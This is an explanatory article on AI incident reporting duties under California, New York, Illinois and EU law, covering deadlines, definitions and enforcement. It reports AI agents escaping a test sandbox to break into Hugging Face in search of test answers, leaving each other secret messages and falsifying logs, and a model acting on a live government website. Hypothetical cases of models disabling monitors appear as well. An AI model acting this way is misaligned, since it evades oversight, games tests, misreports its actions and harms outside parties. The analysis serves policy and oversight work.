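# AI incident reporting laws: duties to report, deadlines, and what regulators can do when a developer stays silent

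## The laws that require AI developers to report incidents

AI incident reporting laws require companies that build advanced AI models to notify a public authority when something goes seriously wrong with one of them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted such laws since 2024. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act places separate duties, with different dates, on providers of the most capable general-purpose models and on providers of "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment or medical devices. The United States has no federal system that generally requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it, according to *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a September Reuters article by Merken and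 Scarcella (2026).

### Why governments want the reports

The most obvious reason to require incident reports is early warning. In the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, legislators said timely reports are essential for public authorities to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* lists the EU's aims as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust.

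Officials also hope to learn from the reports over time. All three state laws require the receiving office to produce a yearly summary of incidents, and in New York and Illinois the summary must include any changes to the law that the office recommends. The reports can also help hold a company accountable, because an attorney general can compare its dated account of an event with what it tells the public. SB 53 separately bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

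These laws depend on the developer to report, because it is often the only party that knows what happened. If a model deceives the people monitoring it during a task inside the company, the evidence is in the company's own logs, where nobody else has reason to look. An air crash or a chemical spill, by contrast, leaves evidence that outsiders can find.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of the AI startup Hugging Face. Anthropic has similarly disclosed that some Claude models broke into three companies' systems during cybersecurity testing. According to Merken and Scarcella, outside researchers have since identified further incidents allegedly involving OpenAI-linked agents. Victims and outside researchers can therefore have evidence of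 an incident too. But a victim sees only an intrusion, and the developer is far better placed to determine which model carried it out, what instructions it had and which controls it bypassed.

Older disclosure laws cover some of the consequences of such events. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they determine that it matters to investors, and all 50 US states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. Merken and Scarcella concluded that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it finds in testing if there is no breach, no effect on investors and no harm to consumers. Until 2026, the public therefore depended largely on what developers chose to publish, and California legislators found that not all developers published enough or did so consistently.

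### From the California Report to three state laws

The state laws date back to 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stronger AI safety bill, and then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. Its recommendations included transparency and incident reporting, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. In SB 53's findings, legislators endorsed the group's principles and described incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's effects after release. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

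All three states now use the definitions from SB 53. A *frontier developer* is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning, and other material changes. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Both kinds of company must report a *critical safety incident*, which covers certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer.

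Few companies meet the definition. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's analysis, counts only a handful of models above the computing threshold today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The firm reads the laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, so a developer's location makes little difference. The threshold may change, because California's Department of Technology must reassess the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

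Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that President Trump had signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws a week earlier. On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed an amendment containing the final text. According to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment aligned some key definitions with those in California's law, but other provisions differ markedly. In the preamble of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the passage on timely incident reports begins with the same words as California's. The deadlines for an ordinary report differ, with California allowing 15 days and New York 72 hours.

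Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its core requirements as substantially the same as those of the other two states. The bill, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires incident reporting from 1 January 2027, when it takes effect, but gives large frontier developers until 1 January 2028 to publish a safety framework and begin independent audits.

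All three legislatures chose to let a developer follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's once the state office has designated the federal standard as equivalent or stricter. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also includes independent audits.

### The two duties in the EU AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, belongs to this class. Providers of these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine these providers a year later. The Act requires a report "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number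 of days. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets deadlines ranging from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, whatever model they run on. Their providers must notify national market surveillance authorities, which police product safety in each member state (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, 2025). The deadlines again run from 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of incident, according to Jones Walker's summary (2025). This duty is legally separate from model providers' duty to report to the AI Office, which the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), expressly leaves out.

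Article 73 will take effect in practice later than August 2026, the start date given in guidance from 2025. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the timetable in *Article 113* of the AI Act. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) records the amending law as in force. The rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the main requirements for those systems, now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

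The realistic starting dates for reporting under Article 73 are December 2027 and August 2028, when the classification rules begin to apply. Until then, the law treats no system as high-risk, so providers have nothing to report under the article. This is so even if Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, as is arguable because it is in a different chapter from the postponed rules.

### The regimes compared

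| Law | Who must report | To which body | Ordinary deadline | Imminent-risk deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | 15 days | 24 hours | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 24 hours | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
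| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | 72 hours | 24 hours | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the code of practice) | No separate rule | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
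| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities; the AI Office for some systems | 2 to 15 days, by type of incident | No separate rule | Set by national law within the Act's limits |

Under SB 53 and the Illinois Act, every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large frontier developers can be fined for failing to. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) shows the same limit on fines in New York.

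If an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer must send the 24-hour report to whichever authority is appropriate for the emergency. This may be the police or a public safety agency rather than the office listed in the table.

### What a report contains and who may read it

The state laws require little information in an incident report. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of its own model. California and Illinois have the same list. The list does not include the cause of the incident, the company's response or the name of the model, although a state office could add such questions to its form. A developer that learns more after filing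 may amend its report, but none of the three laws requires it to. The EU's arrangements for general-purpose models are more demanding. According to act legal, a provider updates its report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then files a final report within 60 days.

Members of the public may also report critical safety incidents through the same state channels. The offices must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

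All three states exempt these reports from their open-records laws, so the public cannot read them. California's legislators justified the exemption by saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials in California and Illinois may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. New York's office has wider discretion over which government bodies receive a report, and it must consider sending reports to the state's attorney general. Illinois does not need that step because its attorney general receives every ordinary report directly.

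Everyone else has to rely on the yearly summary, which may contain only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. California's summaries begin on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. Anonymity will be hard to keep because so few companies are above the threshold. Any useful detail may make the developer easy to guess, but leaving out such detail may mean the summary contains very little.

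### The offices that receive the reports

California has opened a secure portal where developers and members of the public can file incident reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Large frontier developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and the portal accepts these too.

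New York's new Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office (DIGIT) got its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company, will oversee the introduction of the RAISE Act as deputy director. The office opened its online portal on 10 November. For now, the portal is for large frontier developers, which have until 1 January 2027 to register. Chip Dispatch expects them to include OpenAI and Anthropic (*New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The public will be able to report incidents only once the law is in effect, according to Department of Financial Services guidance cited in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

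Registration gives the office a list of the companies it should expect to hear from, which incident reports alone would not provide. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, each large frontier developer must name three contacts and pay a share of the office's running costs, and the office must publish the names of registered developers. A company that operates a frontier model in the state without registering risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

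Illinois has put an existing emergency management agency in charge of incident reports, and the agency must set up a reporting channel in consultation with the attorney general. The state will also keep a register of large frontier developers and charge them for administrative costs, much as New York does.

In the EU, the Digital Omnibus has moved some supervision of AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office alone now supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* advises that providers of high-risk systems in these groups will report serious incidents directly to the AI Office. A company that sells a recruitment tool built on its own model would answer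 to the same office under both articles.

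## Which incidents must be reported

Under the state laws and the EU AI Act, developers must report most incidents only if they caused harm. The main exceptions are models that deceive their own developer, under state law, and serious cybersecurity breaches, under the EU's code of practice. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials concluded that state law did not require a report. Writers on EU law disagree about whether the AI Act required one.

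### The four kinds of critical safety incident

AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute whose definitions all three states use, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
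- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Weights are the numbers that a model learns during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. A developer must report the theft of weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Deception is the only kind of event that a developer must report before any harm has occurred.

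The amount of harm required varies widely. Any bodily injury is enough after a weight theft or a loss of control. A catastrophic risk, however, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three kinds of conduct:

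- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

These conditions exclude many deaths. If a user kills one person with a model's help, the developer does not have to report it, because nobody stole the weights, the model was under control, and one death is far below the threshold.

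The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Intangible property counts towards the $1 billion threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds that a loss in the value of equity, such as a fall in a company's share price, does not.

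The statutes do not define "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques". If an AI agent follows a badly worded instruction and someone is injured, the developer must decide for itself whether that counts as a loss of control.

The definition does not depend on release, so it covers models that a developer uses only internally. A model still in training may be an exception, because the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the computing threshold, and an unfinished training run may not have reached it.

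California encourages developers to report similar incidents involving smaller models but does not require them to. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, contains the same provision. The amendment also relieves the original developer of responsibility for versions of its model that an unaffiliated company has modified.

### Serious incidents in the EU

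The EU definition covers a wider range of harm. Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines a serious incident as an event or malfunction involving an AI system that "directly or indirectly" has one of four results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure that cannot be reversed
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
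- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU AI Act, a single death is enough for an incident to be serious. An infringement of fundamental rights also qualifies, even if it causes no physical or financial harm, so a recruitment tool that unlawfully rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin could cause a serious incident. The state laws have no equivalent provision for fundamental rights.

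The words "directly or indirectly" cover harm that occurs when a person acts on an AI system's output. If a medical AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly led to the injury. Under the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, a provider must report once it establishes a causal link or sees a reasonable likelihood of one, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

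It is harder to decide when harm to property or the environment is "serious". For property, the factors in the European Commission's draft guidance include how significant the damaged property was and how permanent the damage is. For the environment, the draft refers to existing EU directives, which, according to Taylor Wessing, presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems. The draft also notes that providers of high-risk systems must report "widespread infringements", meaning unlawful conduct that harms the collective interests of people in several member states.

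The definition is harder to apply to general-purpose models because it refers to an incident or malfunctioning of an "AI system", while a model provider often supplies only the model on which another company builds a system. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the voluntary code for these models, addresses this by covering harm that the involvement of the provider's model led to, directly or indirectly. A reasonable suspicion of that link is again enough.

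The code also makes serious cybersecurity breaches reportable, even if nobody is injured. These include cyberattacks and the exfiltration of a model's weights, whether by an intruder or by the model itself. The duty covers "the entire model lifecycle", which would include training and testing.

Both additions may go further than the Act. Under the code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict, so a company could argue that a breach with none of the four results in Article 3(49) is not a serious incident. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so an incident involving only an unreleased model could fall outside the Act entirely.

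The Act does not mention near misses. The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not, and it does not require providers to report near misses separately. If a serious incident occurs, the provider must include in its report any related patterns it has found, such as data on near misses.

A provider must also update its Model Report, which explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, if a near miss materially undermines that explanation. The provider must give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of its approval, so the office may eventually learn of the near miss this way.

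### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. According to the legal commentary *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

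OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could test them fully. The models compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, where they were looking for the test answers.

In August two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation for which OpenAI had given them limited access. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in September that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had also left secret messages for one another and falsified parts of their activity logs.

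Nobody died or suffered an injury, and the financial damage was limited. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control in the everyday sense, but the state laws do not treat that as reportable unless it causes death or injury. The only remaining basis for a report was deception. Arnold and Llerena went through the conditions in July and found all of them uncertain:

- The agents may have deceived OpenAI by using stolen answers. But they may also have been using every available means to solve the task, and nothing public at the time showed whether they had tried to hide it.
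- The exclusion for evaluations arguably did not apply. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills in a controlled environment and, as far as the authors knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.
- The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk seemed hardest to meet. Most improvements in AI raise the possible consequences of an agent's actions, and this event was a long way from mass injury or destruction.

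The evidence of falsified logs makes deception much easier to establish. Whether the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk is still debatable. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition, and hundreds of agents carried one out without being instructed to. A regulator could reasonably take that as evidence that a far more damaging attack had become more likely.

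California's officials took a narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. METR and Redwood Research had not yet published their findings about the logs. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Officials in New York and Illinois could interpret the same definition differently once their laws take effect.

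OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. The incident was reportable under the AI Act, but future ones may not be, according to Bastians and Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. One basis for a duty to report is the code of practice, which lists cyberattacks among the breaches companies must report. OpenAI signed the code in 2025, according to Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. The damage to Hugging Face's systems might be another basis, if it was significant and lasting enough to count as serious harm to property.

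Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, argue that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. It caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that this guidance is not binding. They cite Bastians and Herbosch in support, although that article's summary describes the incident as reportable.

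Taken alone, the text of Article 3(49) supports Fischer and Presta's doubts, while the code favours reporting the incident. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. These steps suggest that it considers the incident within its remit, but they do not settle what the Act requires.

If the law defines an incident by the harm it causes, the duty to report depends largely on what a model happens to reach. OpenAI would clearly have had to report the failure of its controls if the agents had entered a hospital's systems and seriously harmed patients, but it might not have had to report the same failure if they had found nothing worth attacking.

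OpenAI has also filed a serious incident report with the Commission about agents that took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis found this event hard to fit within Article 3(49) because it caused no deaths, no disruption of infrastructure and no obvious infringement of fundamental rights. The Commission confirmed receiving the report but did not say which article OpenAI had filed it under.

Companies have some reason to report in doubtful cases, because under the code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission takes the same position in connection with its reporting template, according to act legal.

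### Three invented cases

The table applies the definitions to three invented cases. Article 73 is not relevant to any of them, because none involves a high-risk system.

| Case | California, New York and Illinois | AI Act, Article 55 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model under test for hacking skills escapes its isolated environment and begins probing a hospital's network. Staff stop it before it gets in. | No, unless it deceived the developer and the other conditions are met | No | No incident report, but perhaps an updated Model Report |
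| An intruder copies the weights of a released model. No injury follows. | No | Probably not | Yes |
| An unreleased model that writes code inside the company disables a monitoring tool and falsifies the logs to hide this. | Yes, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No | No incident report, but perhaps an updated Model Report |

In the hospital case, a model that uses an unguarded gap in its test environment without concealing it has deceived nobody, so the state laws require no report. If the model concealed its actions, the developer could not easily rely on the exclusion for evaluations, because the test was for hacking, not deception. The developer would still have to decide whether the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The 24-hour duty does not cover episodes that fall outside these rules, because it also applies only to critical safety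 incidents.

Under EU rules, the escape is a near miss because the model harmed nobody and did not enter the hospital's systems. The code would require an updated Model Report if the escape undermined the developer's case that the risks of this model, or of a similar one already on the market, were acceptable.

The theft of the weights is not a catastrophic risk under the state laws, because the definition requires certain conduct by the model, such as a cyberattack or an escape from control, and a human intruder carried out this theft. This is so even though the laws count intangible property and the weights might be worth more than $1 billion. The developer would have to report later if somebody was injured as a result.

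If someone steals a copy of a model's weights, the developer could argue that it still has the weights and so has suffered no serious harm to property under the AI Act. A company that has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is expected to report the theft within five days, unless it relies on the Act's definition of a serious incident, which takes precedence.

The falsified logs come closest to the state laws' deception category, because the model deceived its developer during ordinary work to defeat monitoring. A company might reasonably decide that a model that hid a skipped software test posed no greater catastrophic risk, but it would find that much harder to conclude if the model had hidden an attempt to copy its own weights. The AI Act requires no report in either case, because none of the harms in Article 3(49) has occurred. Under the code, however, a successful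 attempt to copy the weights would be a reportable breach.

A developer active in both California and the EU may therefore have to report the deception to Cal OES and the weight theft to the AI Office, and neither authority would necessarily learn of both incidents.

### Extending the duty to near misses and internal use

Arnold and Llerena argue that the state definitions are too narrow to be useful. If developers report only deaths and enormous losses, the government will learn little that it does not already know. Under the deception category, a company may need a full investigation to find out whether an incident qualifies, even though the report is meant to produce that kind of information.

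They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when no harm follows. More generally, they would base the duty to report on how much an event could change the understanding of risk, for example because it was unexpected, showed advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or exposed a failure of safety controls. They also call for more attention to unreleased models, which are often more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards.

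The research organisation GovAI made a broader set of proposals in September 2026. In GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara observes that the public learned of recent incidents only through outside researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached and the AI firms' own disclosures. Kara makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
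2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of attributing agents' actions.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

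Requiring reports of near misses would make the greatest difference in the three states, where the existing definition already covers internal use. Explicit rules for training and evaluation would matter more in the EU, whose rules exclude models still in development. They would also make clear whether the state laws cover unfinished models.

Recent events support the case for reporting incidents that cause little harm. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised, so the event falls far below the state thresholds.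 But it showed that the model would act on a live government website when its test environment failed.

Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Afterwards, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put an official in charge of designing the reporting process.

Without a clear duty to report, companies choose when and how to tell those affected. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to inform the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

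The objection to a wider duty is that companies would struggle to know what it covered. Even the present EU definition has drawn broad criticism from industry. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) writes that the Act leaves many of its terms undefined or vague, which confuses companies trying to set up reporting systems.

A duty to report near misses would be even vaguer. The research paper *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, but a definition that works for research may be hard for a company to apply under a deadline. Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and almost any failed attempt to get around a safeguard could have led to harm under different conditions. Having to report every such event would burden regulators as well as developers.

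Arnold and Llerena propose several ways to limit the burden of reporting. Developers could report less urgent events periodically and combine them in anonymised form. If a rapid report would interfere with the response to an incident, developers could send a simple notice first and the details later. The agency could also revise the categories as it learned which events mattered.

These measures would reduce the paperwork, but companies would still have to decide which events counted as near misses. A short list of specific events would be easier to apply, and could include any theft of model weights and any unauthorised access by a model to a system outside its test environment. A company can usually establish whether either has happened without predicting what might have followed. Such a list would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face and the visa applications, but not the ordinary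 failures that testing is meant to produce.

Changing California's definition of a critical safety incident would probably require new legislation, because the Department of Technology's annual review covers only which models and developers fall under the law. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom, however, told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have publicly called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

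## When the deadline starts and what makes a risk imminent

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of the incident. The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois start when the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Under all three laws, a company that has not noticed an incident has no deadline to meet. The 24-hour duty to report emergencies does not cover most dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

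### Suspicion, belief and determination

Under California's statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a frontier developer must report "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident". The statute does not define "discovering", which could mean learning what happened or realising that what happened meets the legal definition of a critical safety incident.

The start date matters most when a model has deceived its developer, because the company must then judge whether the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the company takes three weeks to decide that it does, its report is already six days late if the 15 days began when staff learned of the deception. The company has another 15 days if the period began with its decision.

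New York's wording leaves less room for delay. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start with "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test, in almost the same words.

An engineer who notices an odd log entry that could have an innocent explanation has only a suspicion, which does not start a deadline in any of the three states. A reasonable belief requires facts that would lead a sensible person to conclude that an incident has occurred. A determination is the company's own formal conclusion, usually reached after an investigation and a legal review.

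The reasonable-belief test depends on the facts a company has learned, whether or not anyone there has concluded that an incident occurred. A company therefore gains no time by postponing the meeting at which it would decide. Under New York's law, it is safer to assume that the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred or when it has grounds for a reasonable belief that one did, whichever comes first. A developer could argue that the word "or" in the law lets it choose between the two, but then any developer could wait for its own determination, and the reasonable-belief test would have no effect.

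The EU rules can require a report earlier. Under Article 73, a provider must report immediately once it is reasonably likely that its high-risk system caused the harm. If somebody has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The deadlines in the Act are outer limits, so a provider that is sure of the facts on day one should not wait until day 15.

The limits depend on the type of harm. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) sets out those in Article 73, and the code of practice for general-purpose models uses much the same scale:

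| Type of incident | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of practice (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

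Article 73 starts the deadline when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident, and the code starts it when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. The difference may be small in practice, because an event is a serious incident under the Act only if an AI system led to it. A company that reads about a fatal accident on 1 May and learns on 10 May that its model played a part could argue under either set of rules that the 10 days began on 10 May.

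### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

None of the three state laws explains whose knowledge counts as the developer's. US courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their duties. Under that approach, Illinois's 72-hour deadline could start running when one engineer has enough facts, even if she tells nobody. A company would have reason to argue that only the knowledge of its executives or safety team should count.

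The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois law offer one clue about whose knowledge counts as the company's. Both states protect "covered employees", which Illinois defines as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition isn't formally connected to the deadlines, but if one of these employees knows the facts, the company would struggle to claim that it didn't.

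Developers now use AI models to search their logs for misconduct, and a monitoring model may flag an incident in an alert that no employee opens. The state laws do not settle whether the company has then "learned" the facts. A regulator could argue that the company chose the monitor and is responsible for reading its output, but the ordinary meaning of "learning" and "discovering" suggests that a person has to know.

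Some older laws avoid this uncertainty. The US health privacy rules treat a data breach as discovered on the first day an organisation would have known of it with reasonable diligence. Under such a rule, the deadline for an unread alert would start on the day a careful company would have read it. None of the three state AI laws contains this wording.

Under the EU AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk system, called deployers, must immediately tell the provider about a serious incident. In the Commission's draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours, according to Freshfields. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duties. The state laws place no such duty on a developer's customers, so a developer may hear of an injury late or not at all.

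### Which emergencies the 24-hour duty covers

All three states require a developer to report within 24 hours of learning that a critical safety incident has put people at "imminent risk" of death or serious injury. The 24-hour deadline therefore applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident and also threatens people's lives or physical safety in the near future.

Developers have to warn of an imminent risk only if a critical safety incident has already occurred, which excludes some of the gravest dangers. Suppose a developer finds that a user has made a nerve agent with its model's help and plans to release the nerve agent the next day. The risk of death is imminent, but nobody has been harmed, nobody has stolen the model's weights, and the model has neither escaped control nor deceived its developer. The event is therefore not a critical safety incident, and the developer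 has no duty under these laws to warn anyone.

A model's deception can be a critical safety incident before any harm occurs. For example, if a model that runs laboratory equipment disables a safety monitor, falsifies the logs and starts producing something toxic, the developer would probably have to report it within 24 hours. In other cases, the 24-hour deadline applies only if an incident has already caused harm and threatens to cause more, such as when an agent outside its developer's control has injured one person and is still running.

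A court might want to read the duty more broadly, since its evident purpose is to save lives, but "critical safety incident" is a defined term, which leaves little room to do so. Public descriptions of the laws can differ from their text. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, wrote that developers would have to report incidents that "could cause harm to the state", which is much wider than the Act's definition.

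Voluntary federal guidance from October 2026 comes closer to covering dangerous events that cause no harm. According to Hoefer, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if this affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. An agent that escaped and came close to shutting down a hospital's ventilators would fall under these definitions. The case of the user with the nerve agent would not, because the model did what he asked.

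None of the state laws defines "imminent". The word ordinarily means "about to happen", and the federal guidance uses it alongside "reasonably foreseeable", which suggests that an imminent risk is closer than one a company can merely foresee. A machine running without its safety limits poses an imminent risk, while stolen weights that someone might use to build a weapon next year probably do not. The laws also do not specify how likely the harm must be, so a developer has to decide whether a small chance of many deaths tomorrow is enough.

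The danger must be physical, and the threatened injury must be serious. An attack about to destroy $2 billion worth of data does not start the 24-hour period unless it also endangers people.

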